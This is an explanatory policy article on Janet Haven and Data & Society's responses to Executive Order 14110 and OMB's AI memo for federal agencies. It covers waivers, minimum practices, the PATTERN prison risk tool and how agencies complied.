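# Janet Haven and Data &amp; Society on Biden-era federal AI policy: Executive Order 14110, the OMB memo and the Senate AI Insight Forums

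## Janet Haven, Data &amp; Society and Executive Order 14110

Janet Haven is the executive director of Data & Society, an independent nonprofit institute in the United States that researches the social effects of AI and automation. In 2023 and 2024 she and the institute responded to three federal efforts to govern AI. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets binding management rules for federal agencies, wrote rules for the agencies' own use of AI. In autumn 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted the AI Insight Forums, nine meetings with outside experts, to prepare for legislation. Haven and Data & Society supported much of this work. A good part of their criticism concerned whom a rule binds and whether it outlasts the president who made it.

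Haven started out in technology start-ups in Central Europe, spent 14 years in philanthropy, and joined Data & Society in 2016, two years after danah boyd publicly launched it. In a 2023 interview with the ACM, a professional society for computing, she called the institute's methods sociotechnical, meaning that its researchers study a system together with the people and institutions around it and never assume that its technical properties alone will predict its effects. She also said that voluntary good behaviour by AI companies is necessary but cannot protect basic rights, because without government enforcement companies have strong incentives to push the risks of their products onto the public.

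In April 2022 the Secretary of Commerce appointed Haven to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Data & Society's *Janet Haven Appointed to the National AI Advisory Committee* (2022) lists 26 other appointees, from universities, companies and civil society. She served until 2025 and, according to her Data & Society biography, chaired the committee's Rights, Trust, and Safety working group.

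Haven's seat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee complicates the record a little, because the committee also published its own views. In *Member Perspective*, from April 2023, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) partly disagreed with the committee's first-year report. The four members had wanted the committee to build its work on a rights-based framework such as the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and they considered the report's mere reference to the Blueprint insufficient. They also asked Congress for legislation and objected to how little the report had on AI in the criminal legal system. The committee's *In Support of the Executive Order* (2023) "strongly supports" EO 14110 and welcomes Biden's adoption of several of the committee's recommendations, but it is a collective statement and therefore weak evidence of what Haven herself thought.

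### The Blueprint, and four kinds of legal force

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is behind nearly everything Haven and Data & Society asked for. It has five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems.** An automated system should work, and it should not endanger people.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Algorithms should not discriminate, and their designers and users should treat people equitably.
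- **Data privacy.** People should have built-in protection against abusive data practices and a say in how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use, and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a human being who can put a problem right.

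The Blueprint is a white paper, and an agency could ignore all five of its principles without breaking any rule. Its publisher, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, attached a disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy".

An executive order is stronger because it is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and agencies have to carry it out within the law. Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023) describe its limits in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability for artificial intelligence*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. A president cannot use an order to create new agencies or to grant new regulatory powers over private companies, and the next president can undo it.

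An OMB memo ranks below an executive order and is much more specific. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) call such memos "intermediate instruments" that turn a president's principles into requirements concrete enough for an agency to follow and for OMB to check. A memo binds agencies and affects companies only indirectly, when they sell to the government. OMB's AI rules had more than one legal basis, because Congress had told OMB to write such guidance in a 2020 act and again in 2022, before Biden gave his own instruction.

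A statute is the only one of the four that can place new duties directly on private companies and that a later president cannot simply withdraw. Haven had been asking for one since before the order was issued. Haven and Friedler (2023) argued in *The Senate doesn't need to start from scratch on AI legislation* that Congress could already build on the Blueprint.

Data & Society meanwhile pressed Biden to go as far as an order could. On 3 August 2023, it and eight other organisations signed a letter, on the letterhead of the think tank Center for American Progress (2023), asking him to make the Blueprint binding on every federal agency, contractor and grantee in the coming order. Agency plans would be due in 90 days and full implementation within a year. They wrote that no agency should use an AI system unless it is "shown to be effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory". They allowed no exemption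 for law enforcement or national security. On 5 September, more than sixty groups, again including Data & Society, signed a shorter Center for American Progress (2023) letter. They warned that they would not think it sufficient for the White House merely to put the Blueprint into OMB's guidance.

### What Biden ordered

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, opens with eight principles for the whole government. The fourth is closest to Data & Society's concerns. In it, Biden declared that AI policy must be consistent with advancing equity and civil rights, and that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lack equal opportunity. He said AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and named the Blueprint as one of the steps he meant to build on. A later section directs the attorney general to bring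 together the heads of the federal civil rights offices to determine how to apply civil rights law to harms from AI, and perhaps how to extend its reach.

In section 10.1(b), the operative passage on the government's own conduct, Biden instructed OMB to write minimum practices for government uses of AI "that impact people's rights or safety". These are the tests, assessments and consultations that an agency must complete to use such a system. OMB published its draft two days after the order.

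The duties on developers of the most powerful models have a different legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order's definition covers models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well (or that someone could easily modify to perform well) at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

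Companies had to report their training plans, their protections for the training process, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

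The order had one set of rules based on how an agency's use of a system affects people, and another based on how much computation went into a model and what dangerous capabilities it might have. Data & Society was enthusiastic about the first set.

### The response from Haven and her institute

Data & Society published its own reaction in a short, unsigned text accompanying an online event on 7 November, *Decoding the AI Executive Order* (2023). The institute was "heartened" by the attention to some of AI's most pressing real-world harms. It was "especially encouraged" that Biden would apply mandatory rights-protecting practices to the government's own use of AI, and it noted how heavily these drew on the Blueprint. It worried about execution, because the administration had a very ambitious plan and a short timeline, and would have to mobilize money and people quickly across the government.

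That text has nothing on the reporting duties for developers. It would be a mistake to take this for opposition, and the Brookings article, which came out nine days later, shows why. Haven wrote it with Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, and Brian Chen, Data & Society's policy director, so it is the fullest statement on the order to carry her name, though a joint one. Friedler and colleagues call preemptive testing combined with mandatory reporting "potentially useful". They had three complaints about the details:

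- Because the duty rested on the Defense Production Act, it reached only concerns such as cybersecurity, bioweapons and critical infrastructure, when public worry about generative AI goes well beyond these.
- The definitions appeared to come wholesale from a policy document by OpenAI and other authors, and the size thresholds had little justification behind them, so they might miss the systems with the most potential for harm as the technology changed.
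- Red-teaming was the only accountability method for generative AI, although it works best alongside others, such as impact assessments and public consultation.

The Federal Register text mostly supports the first complaint. The interim list of red-team results that companies had to report covers biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. It omits discrimination, even though the order's general definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs. The second complaint seems slightly overstated about the computing thresholds, which the order made provisional. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep updating them.

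The three authors most liked what they called "hard accountability", meaning duties that agencies and companies have to meet, as opposed to voluntary standards and promises. Most of their evidence for it comes from OMB's draft memo. They acknowledged that the order's protections for workers amount to guidance and best practices, while the draft memo would make agencies apply safeguards when they use AI to set terms of employment. They also welcomed a focus on "current harms and not existential risk". That phrase describes the civil rights and government-use provisions well, but it fits the developer provisions less well because the order's definition includes evasion of human control as one of the dangers.

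They went further on staffing than the institute's text did. The order and the draft memo together contained well over 100 pages of government tasks, and the White House had 45 days to work out how to recruit the necessary people. The authors thought choosing those people would be harder than recruiting them. If agencies hired only technologists, they would lack the lawyers, social scientists and specialists in fields such as health or criminal justice needed for the rights provisions. The authors also saw no major new commitment to research funding.

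Compared with the summer's letters, their list of omissions suggests how much Data & Society had gained. Biden did not make the Blueprint binding. He told OMB to write mandatory practices that drew on it, which was more than the bare OMB guidance the September signatories had rejected in advance, but less than they had asked for. The order left national security systems to separate guidance, due in 270 days, and the authors pointed out that many applications could be classed as such systems. It set no requirements for cities, states and other recipients of federal grants. The authors would also have liked outright bans on some practices, such as police use of affective computing (software meant to read people's emotions), and wanted companies to report the energy and water that their largest systems consume.

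Haven said less about the order in her solo writing. In a footnote to her December 2023 statement to the Senate, she cited it as one of the "leading policy approaches" that Congress should draw on.

Data & Society had a stake in the policies it was judging. Two of the four speakers at its November event had coauthored the Blueprint: Friedler, a senior policy fellow at the institute, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist on its board. Friedler had worked on the Blueprint inside the White House and, according to a biographical note in Friedler and Selbst, also contributed to OMB's AI memo. When the institute praised the order for borrowing from the Blueprint, it was praising the influence of its own people. The order did borrow from the Blueprint, which Biden cited by name.

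### Other reactions, and the end of the order

Fight for the Future (2023), a digital rights group that had signed the same September letter, was much less satisfied with the order. Its managing director, Caitlin Seeley George, called the order a positive step but saw a "gaping hole" where limits on law enforcement should have been. She argued that predictive policing, pretrial risk assessments and facial recognition were among the most harmful uses of AI, and that Biden had mainly responded by asking for reports. She said the order would be toothless if agencies did the bare minimum.

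Seeley George and Haven probably differ partly because of timing. Seeley George wrote on the day of the order, before OMB's draft included criminal risk assessments among the systems that would need safeguards. But they also had a disagreement that the draft would not have settled. Seeley George held that there is no "best" practice for automated decisions about hiring, sentencing, parole or military action, and that government should forbid them. Haven and her coauthors wanted some bans too, but they mainly emphasized a procedure in which agencies assess a system, consult the people it affects, and stop if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Whether that is enough depends on how honestly agencies assess tools they already want to use.

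Other critics responded to the order in New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023). Charlton McIlwain of New York University found it strong on civil rights but weak on equity, a word Biden used without defining. Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University asked whether the attention to risk was crowding out the good that AI could do in government. Venkatasubramanian, writing in his own name, called the section on innovation "surprisingly bold" but thought its focus on science and engineering overlooked how much effective AI work is sociotechnical. Haven and her coauthors made much the same objection about research.

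The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), which rescinded 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda.

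## The draft rules for federal agencies: what Data & Society wanted kept and changed

Data & Society sent OMB its comments on the draft memo on 5 December 2023. Sorelle Friedler and Brian Chen, Haven's coauthors on the Brookings article, signed them. About a week later, Friedler and Chen (2023) announced the filing in *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum*. Haven's name is on neither document, so the comments are the institute's position and are evidence of her own view only where they overlap with the Brookings article, which praised the same draft. Most of the comments are requests to add or delete particular words in the procedure the draft set out.

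### How the draft worked

Under OMB's draft memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an agency would start with a system's purpose. OMB listed eleven groups of purposes that it presumed to affect people's rights, including predicting whether someone will reoffend, screening tenants and job applicants, deciding on government benefits, and detecting emotions. A parallel list for safety included dams, vehicles and nuclear reactors. The presumption applied if an agency used AI to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome, so a tool that only advised a human official could count. Agencies would also have to check every unlisted use against the general definition of rights-impacting AI.

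An agency could rebut the presumption if its Chief AI Officer, who was supposed both to promote AI in the agency and to enforce the rules, decided that a particular system did not meet the definition. The officer needed a written risk assessment of that system in its context and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

If the presumption stood, the agency had to carry out the minimum practices. There were fourteen for rights-impacting AI, and the first eight also applied to safety-impacting AI:

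- **Before use (three).** Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data; test the system in realistic conditions; and get an evaluation from an office that had no direct part in developing it.
- **During use (five).** Monitor the system, with a human review at least once a year; reduce new risks; train the operators; keep a human involved in high-risk decisions; and describe the system in the public AI use case inventory.
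- **For rights-impacting AI only (six).** Check for bias and for unequal performance across demographic groups; consult affected people; keep watching for discrimination; notify people whom a decision harms; give them human review and a possible remedy; and let people opt out where practicable.

Under several of the practices, an agency should not use a system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, if tests did not show that it would work, or if the agency could not adequately reduce a disparity between groups. From 1 August 2024, agencies would have to stop using any covered system that did not comply with the practices until it did.

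An agency that could not meet the deadline could ask OMB for a time-limited extension. Waivers were easier to get, because the agency's own Chief AI Officer granted them. The officer could waive one or more practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days but did not need OMB's approval. A waiver lasted as long as the agency used the system, though the officer had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly. The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems, or research and development.

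### What the institute wanted to keep

Data & Society's *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023) praises this design before asking for changes. The institute particularly liked the presumption because it spares agencies a long investigation when the harm is already public knowledge. In effect, it wrote, "OMB has already conducted the risk assessment on their behalf." It backed the list with more than eighty footnotes, including reports of police wrongly arresting people after false facial recognition matches. Many of the footnotes concern companies, schools, hospitals and local police, so they are good evidence that a type of tool can do harm but weaker evidence about any particular federal system.

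The institute also wanted OMB to keep impact assessments and public consultation, which it considered the best available accountability standards when used together. Above all, it did not want OMB to weaken the ban on using systems that fail the minimum practices.

### The changes it asked for

OMB's draft waiver clause would have let a Chief AI Officer waive all fourteen practices for the same system. Data & Society wanted OMB to rule out waivers for six of them: the impact assessment, real-world testing, ongoing monitoring with human review, the reduction of new risks, the checks for bias and disparities, and continued monitoring for discrimination. It argued that these establish whether a system works, whether it is safe, and whether it discriminates. Agencies could still have waived the other eight, which include independent evaluation, notice and human review. Public consultation is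 also among the eight, which is a little surprising given how highly the institute rated it.

Where an officer could still waive a practice, the institute wanted a separate justification and risk assessment for each waiver. OMB's wording arguably implied this already, but an agency could have read it as allowing one explanation for several waivers. The institute thought this strictness was fair because the practices already contained many qualifiers, such as "where appropriate" and "where possible".

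The institute asked OMB to delete one such phrase, "to the extent practicable", which qualified the duty to consult affected groups. Agencies short of staff might have decided that public meetings, requests for comment and talks with unions were all impracticable. Without it, the duty would still have had to be consistent with the law and government-wide guidance. The institute also feared that agencies would hold a few token listening sessions, which the deletion would not prevent. Its proposed inventory questions might help a little, since an agency would have to publish whom it consulted, what they said and what it changed as a result.

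The institute found that the minimum practices omitted, or only partly covered, two principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. One was data privacy. OMB had limited the draft to risks from relying on AI in decisions, and left the privacy of training and input data to other federal policies. The institute thought OMB had missed a major opportunity, because data are a key part of any AI system. It proposed a data minimisation practice, worded from the Blueprint, under which agencies would collect only the data strictly required for a specific goal, assess the privacy risks of any new use, and delete the data as soon as they can.

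OMB's draft "strongly encouraged" agencies to explain decisions and added in a footnote that exact explanations are often not technically feasible. Data & Society also wanted agencies to be required to give people the main reasons for any adverse decision that AI had meaningfully influenced, because people have little to contest without them. It noted that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already requires lenders to give specific reasons for adverse decisions, even when AI informed them. It also cited free software that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output.

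OMB recommended that AI bought by agencies show "due respect for our Nation's values" and comply with the law. The institute traced the phrase to a 2020 executive order and considered it weaker than Biden's orders, which told agencies to advance equity. It wanted the procurement principles to do the same. It also saw no reason for bought systems to face lighter requirements than those agencies built themselves. The draft's minimum practices covered bought systems, but its section on contracts contained only recommendations. The institute wanted agencies to write the practices into contracts as required clauses and to hire an outside evaluator at the same time. It wanted federal grants to carry the same conditions, because the federal government would otherwise be paying states and cities to use systems that its own rules forbid.

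Data & Society proposed about a dozen additions to the presumed list and cited documented harm for most of them. They included adoption matching, automated work scheduling, discipline based on third-party ratings, housing advertisements, biometrics in schools and public housing, and software that summarises doctors' notes. It also wanted "risk assessments" added next to "decisions" in the entries on criminal justice, immigration detention and child welfare. A score that a judge reads is not itself a decision, and an agency might have used that distinction to avoid the rules, although the phrase "meaningfully influence" probably covered such scores already.

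Lastly, the institute asked for much fuller inventories. It wanted agencies to publish test results by demographic group, how they had weighed benefits against risks, how many systems they had left out, and how many waivers they had granted for each practice. The institute argued that impact assessments cannot make an agency accountable unless the public can see their methods and results, and it had evidence that agencies were leaving things out.

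### PATTERN, a tool missing from the inventory

The Department of Justice had listed four uses of AI in its published inventory: identifying where samples of heroin and cocaine come from, ranking tips to the FBI by urgency, grouping similar records schedules, and searching documents for material covered by attorney-client privilege. The department did not list PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, although its Bureau of Prisons had been scoring people with it since January 2020.

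PATTERN estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), it uses four factors that a prisoner cannot change and eleven that may change over time, such as misconduct in prison. The total score puts the prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Only people in the two lower levels can receive time credits, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The credits can move them earlier to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release.

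Whether the draft memo would have reached PATTERN depends on the definition of AI. The tool comes from regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. A logistic regression, for example, estimates the probability of an event as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where each x is a fact about a person, and b and the weights w are numbers that a computer has fitted to past cases. If someone then turns the weights into whole points, a clerk can do the sum by hand. PATTERN's developers used a method called boosted regression to find the best combination of variables in the records of people released between fiscal years 2009 and 2013. Prison staff got a points sheet.

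An official could easily take that sheet for an ordinary checklist, since the finished sheet does not learn while staff use it. OMB excluded systems whose behaviour comes only from human-defined rules, but it included supervised machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to examples with known outcomes, and said that technical complexity was irrelevant. PATTERN appears to count as AI under that text because its weights came from data. But OMB offered these clarifications only as context that "may assist" in reading the statutory definition. Data & Society argued that linear and logistic regression are machine learning, citing a standard textbook, and asked OMB to write that the clarifications guide and extend the definition.

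If PATTERN is AI, the presumption applies, because the list names "criminal recidivism prediction". A Chief AI Officer would struggle to show that a score that decides eligibility for credits has no significant effect on anyone. The Justice Department would then have had to complete the fourteen practices, and it had already done work that resembled some of them. Congress required it to publish a review every year. After releasing the first version in 2019, the department took public comments and removed age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, two variables that people believed made racial disparities worse. That is decent evidence for the institute's view that consultation can change a system before anyone uses it.

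The check for disparities would have been much harder to satisfy. Reviewers for the National Institute of Justice found that PATTERN ranked prisoners fairly well overall, scoring 0.75 to 0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But they found statistically significant differences between racial and ethnic groups in 28 of their 48 tests. PATTERN overestimated Black women's general reoffending by 6 to 7 percent in relative terms, and underestimated Native Americans' by 12 to 15 percent. The reviewers cautioned that such results do not necessarily invalidate a tool, particularly with large samples. The development data also contained errors. When the reviewers provisionally corrected them, a little over 4 percent of prisoners crossed the line that decides eligibility for credits. Connecticut Public (2022) carried an NPR report in which the Justice Department conceded that the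 tool's next version would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues".

Under the draft, the department would have had to reduce these disparities adequately or stop using PATTERN. Stopping would have been difficult because Congress had ordered the department to have a risk assessment system for every federal prisoner. A Chief AI Officer could plausibly have waived the disparity rule as an unacceptable impediment. The institute's list of practices that no one could waive would have removed that option. The list would not have settled what to do if the department could not reduce the disparities adequately, because the minimum practices did not apply where the law prevented agencies from following them.

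The department eventually listed the tool. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* found PATTERN among 315 entries in the 2025 inventory. The entry classes it as agentic AI, software that carries out tasks with some independence, and gives July 2025 as the date it came into use. But GAO reported in January 2026 that the latest version dated from May 2022. The entry may refer to some new software around the tool. Even a long inventory can therefore leave the public with a poor idea of what an agency is using.

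### Objections about cost, capacity and flexibility

Two other commenters supported the draft in general terms but thought OMB was already asking too much and wanted it narrower. Stanford RegLab (2023), a university group that works with agencies on data science, sent a letter from six people with long experience of government and technology, writing in their individual capacities. One of them, Daniel Ho, sat on the National AI Advisory Committee with Haven. SIIA's *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023) came from a trade association of nearly 400 companies, which has an interest in easy sales to government.

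Stanford RegLab mainly objected that the draft applied the same procedures to very different risks. The rules covered decisions about any "government benefits or services", which could include campsite permits. Taken to an extreme, they might oblige the Postal Service to let people opt out of the digit recognition it began adopting in 1965. Chief AI Officers could exempt such systems, but RegLab doubted that many would, since granting an exception invites scrutiny. It wanted to limit the rules to AI that is the "principal basis" for a decision. SIIA proposed "flipping the presumption" for some practices, so that they would become recommendations where the risk was lower.

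In its comments, Data & Society asked to keep the phrase "meaningfully influence." A human is often involved in the final decision, so under a "principal basis" test an agency could argue that the decision rested mainly on the human's judgment. PATTERN would probably be covered under either wording, but a pretrial risk score that a judge weighs with other evidence might not be covered under "principal basis." The institute wrote at length about agencies that dodge the rules but did not consider cautious officials' incentive to apply them to everything.

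The two letters conflict over document handling. Stanford RegLab counted summarising and searching documents among the low-level uses that should not trigger the full procedure, whereas the institute wanted the presumed list to include software that summarises doctors' notes. Its caution seems reasonable in that case, because an official who decides a disability claim from a summary may never see what the software left out. The full procedure would be much harder to justify for software that only turns a scanned page into text.

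SIIA warned that agencies lacked money and staff. It called independent evaluation "extremely burdensome" and preferred self-assessment for most systems. It also thought consultation might be impractical during development, since private companies build much of what agencies use. Data & Society agreed that agencies were short of staff but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that overstretched agencies are the most likely to find consultation impracticable. It called the procedures "achievable" but gave no estimate of their cost. The extra staff it requested were for enforcement bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, and would do little to help an agency test its own benefits software.

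Consultation need not have been as slow as the critics feared. Stanford RegLab cited an audit in which major federal rulemakings took about four years on average, but OMB would have accepted user testing, customer feedback or a public meeting. The deletion the institute wanted would not have forced the tax authority to consult tax cheats, another of the Stanford group's examples. A Chief AI Officer could still have waived consultation with a written reason, because it was not among the six practices that the institute wanted to protect from waivers. An agency would then have had to record an omission that it could otherwise make quietly, which is a good argument for the deletion, though the institute did not make it. For systems that agencies buy, the institute wanted affected groups to help decide whether a system is needed at all, and an agency can ask them that before it signs a contract.

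The dispute about explanations is partly factual. Stanford RegLab held that AI explanations lack a scientific basis, while the institute held that useful ones are feasible for every type of system. The lending rule shows that regulators already demand reasons, but software could still generate inaccurate ones. Inaccuracy is hardly a problem with a points sheet like PATTERN's, because anyone can see which items raised the score, but it is a serious problem with a large neural network.

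SIIA also objected to disclosing details of training data, which vendors treat as trade secrets, though it would accept disclosing summary information. Some of what the institute wanted published, such as the number of people from each demographic group in the data, might count as summary information.

Under the draft, an agency should not use a tool if it cannot adequately reduce the tool's significant disparities, even if the human process the tool would replace is worse. Stanford RegLab wanted to permit such a tool where it reduces disparities compared with existing practice, and noted that human decisions on food assistance contain errors 44 percent of the time. Data & Society asked OMB to keep the rule intact and did not discuss how tools compare with existing practice. That is a gap, since a ban can leave people with the worse process. RegLab's exception is also risky, because the agency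 that wants the tool would also be the one measuring the process it would replace.

Either approach requires demographic data that many agencies do not have. Stanford RegLab reported that 21 of 25 agencies filing equity plans had noted serious problems with such data. Data & Society wanted agencies to publish results for each demographic group and also to collect as little personal information as possible. These requests are compatible because its text on data minimisation would let agencies collect data strictly needed for a stated goal, which could include testing for discrimination. An agency would have to declare that purpose in advance and find a lawful way to get the data.

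## The final rules for federal agencies: Haven's assessment and what followed

OMB issued its final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Haven published her assessment, *The OMB Memo Shows That AI Can Be Governed*, the next day in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. She wrote it alone, so it is better evidence of her own view than the Brookings article or the institute's comments on the draft. Haven (2024) told anyone worried about AI's effects on people to feel "cautiously optimistic".

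Haven was cautious because she expected agencies to find the memo hard to carry out. She was optimistic mostly because it set a precedent. OMB had written rules for AI systems already in use at agencies, and an agency that could not meet the rules for a system would have to stop using it. Haven took this as a sign that governments can set rules for AI, enforce them and hold people to account, and she wanted Congress to do the same. She thought the European Union had already shown it was possible by passing its AI Act. The memo was a day old, so she could judge only its text.

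### Haven's reading of the memo

Haven drew three principles from it:

- A government that uses AI on people has to evaluate and justify that choice. Democratic governments owe this to the public under a binding social contract, which even a well-intentioned company does not have.
- "Tech can't fix the tech." AI systems are sociotechnical, so evaluators have to look at them where agencies use them and consult the people they are most likely to affect.
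- Some uses carry more risk to rights and safety than others, and need special and sustained attention.

Haven acknowledged that the argument about technology is only implicit in the memo, but the text supports it reasonably well. OMB required agencies to test systems in realistic conditions and to train staff against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. But agencies had to consult affected communities only about rights-impacting AI, and their own officials could waive even that requirement.

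She then said the country still needed the capacity to govern, which she called a muscle that the United States had let weaken. She wanted agencies to employ people who could test systems, document their methods, and refer cases to civil rights and privacy divisions. She also wanted outside researchers to use the published inventories and waivers to check independently whether the procedures protect people. Above all, she wanted legislation, because OMB's rules bind only federal agencies. A federal housing office that screened tenants with AI would have to follow the memo's minimum practices, but a private landlord using the same software would not. Haven thought the memo could influence companies through procurement, but far less than a statute could.

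Haven's sharpest criticism concerned the Chief AI Officers, whose double role came with broad discretion to interpret OMB's rules. She thought this could become a powerful accountability role, but that it was "perhaps the weakest part of the policy" if the officer did not care much about rights and safety. The final text supports her concern, since OMB told the officers to advocate for the benefits of AI inside the agency and in public, and also let them excuse a system from the minimum practices.

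Haven's remedy was to choose committed officers and support them, with help from the AI Governance Boards that large agencies had to set up. A deputy secretary would chair each board, and its members would include civil rights and privacy officials, but OMB did not give the boards a vote on waivers. Data & Society had proposed a firmer remedy in December, when it asked OMB to prohibit any officer from waiving six practices. Haven did not mention this or any of the institute's other requests in her article.

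### What happened to the institute's requests

OMB moved the compliance deadline from 1 August to 1 December 2024 and kept the basic design. It increased the minimum practices for rights-impacting AI from fourteen to fifteen by separating periodic human review from routine monitoring. It also kept the rule Data & Society cared about most, which requires agencies to stop using systems that do not comply.

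It is hard to know who persuaded OMB to make the changes it did, because Data & Society had allies asking for many of the same things. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation*, from January 2024, summarises the requests of nine organisations, including Data & Society, and notes which of them made each one. The last column of the table counts the other organisations that the paper credits with a related request.

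| Data & Society's request | Final memo | Outcome | Others asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six practices that no officer can waive | Officers may waive any practice | Not met | 7 |
| Separate reasons for each waived practice, and strict public reporting | No explicit rule on separate reasons; yearly certification and a published summary of each waiver | Partly met | 7 |
| Delete "to the extent practicable" from the duty to consult | Deleted | Met | 0 |
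| Give people the main reasons for adverse decisions | Only existing legal duties to explain apply | Not met | 3 |
| Add a data minimisation practice | Not added | Not met | 2 |
| Make the notes on the definition of AI "guide" and "extend" it | The notes "should guide interpretation" | Partly met | 3 |
| Apply the practices to federal grants | Encouraged, not required | Not met | 4 |
| Keep the presumed list and its threshold, and add to the list | Several additions, but a higher threshold | Partly met | 3 |

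The consultation wording is the change most likely to reflect Data & Society's own influence, because the Center for Democracy & Technology's summary credits that request only to the institute. But the summary covers only nine of the organisations that commented. OMB also responded to Stanford RegLab's concern about consulting tax cheats by adding that an agency looking for fraud did not have to consult its suspects, though it might need to talk to a representative group.

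Officers could still waive every practice for one system, and a single waiver could cover a group of closely related systems with nearly identical risks. The new public disclosure was an improvement, because outsiders could at least read the reasons for waivers.

OMB conceded almost nothing on explanations, only softening its footnote on exact explanations from "often not" technically feasible to "may not be". It also kept privacy out of the memo. Friedler and Selbst offer two reasons, one of them anecdotal. Some officials believed that the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient, which made new privacy rules hard to justify internally. Privacy was also the responsibility of a different OMB office from the one that led work on the memo.

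The final rules improved the definition of AI because officials could no longer treat OMB's notes as optional. Friedler and Selbst point out that the notes keep linear and logistic regression within the rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses a set of logistic regressions to estimate the health risks of veterans in its care.

Some entries on the presumed list closely match the institute's suggestions. Data & Society had proposed the words "recommendations, decisions, or risk assessments" for the entry on child welfare, and OMB used them exactly. It also added adoption matching, which the institute had suggested, and risk assessments in immigration cases. It did not add housing advertisements or software that summarises doctors' notes.

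But OMB also made the list easier to avoid. The presumption now applied only if AI "significantly", rather than "meaningfully", influenced the outcome. OMB also defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision, which is close to what Stanford RegLab had asked for. A pretrial risk score might significantly influence a judge and so fall under the presumption, but a Chief AI Officer could still exempt it by finding that the judge had relied principally on other evidence. The word "a" limits this exemption a little, since a decision can have more than one principal basis.

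OMB narrowed the rule on disparities too. The final memo still required agencies to reduce harmful disparities, but they had to stop using a system only if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. This weakened the rule for tools like PATTERN, whose racial disparities may be large enough to matter without being illegal.

The institute had wanted agencies to write the minimum practices into their contracts, but OMB offered only recommendations in M-24-10. In September 2024, OMB issued separate purchasing rules that required agencies to ensure that the AI they bought complied with the practices whenever it affected rights or safety.

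### What agencies did by the deadline

By 1 December 2024, an agency had to comply, stop using the system, grant itself a waiver, or have an extension. OMB could grant extensions of up to a year, which could not be renewed. To get one, the agency had to apply by 15 October and explain why it could not comply in time and how it eventually would.

Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI across the government in the 2024 inventory. Friedler and Selbst compare two departments with similar numbers:

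| | Veterans Affairs | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses reported | 229 | 240 |
| Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | 145 | 140 |
| Extensions | Almost all of the 145 | None |
| Risks reported for systems in use | Detailed, where there was no extension | "None", for every system the department had to assess |

Justice had fewer extensions, but its entries suggest that it was not the more compliant department. It reported no risks for ShotSpotter, which listens for gunshots, although a study funded by the department itself had raised problems with the technology. It also reported none for some biometric systems, a type of AI with well-documented risks of bias.

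Veterans Affairs, by contrast, wrote at length about REACH VET, a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide. Officials worried that clinicians might rely too heavily on its estimates. They also wrote that a biased model could allocate care unfairly, and that REACH VET's performance was getting worse while they prepared an update.

This is good evidence for Haven's worry about discretion, because two departments worked under the same rules and one could apparently satisfy its Chief AI Officer by writing a single word. It is weaker evidence about which assessments were done, because Justice officials may have done some that they did not summarise in the inventory. Friedler and Selbst also give no figures for waivers, the power that most concerned Data & Society.

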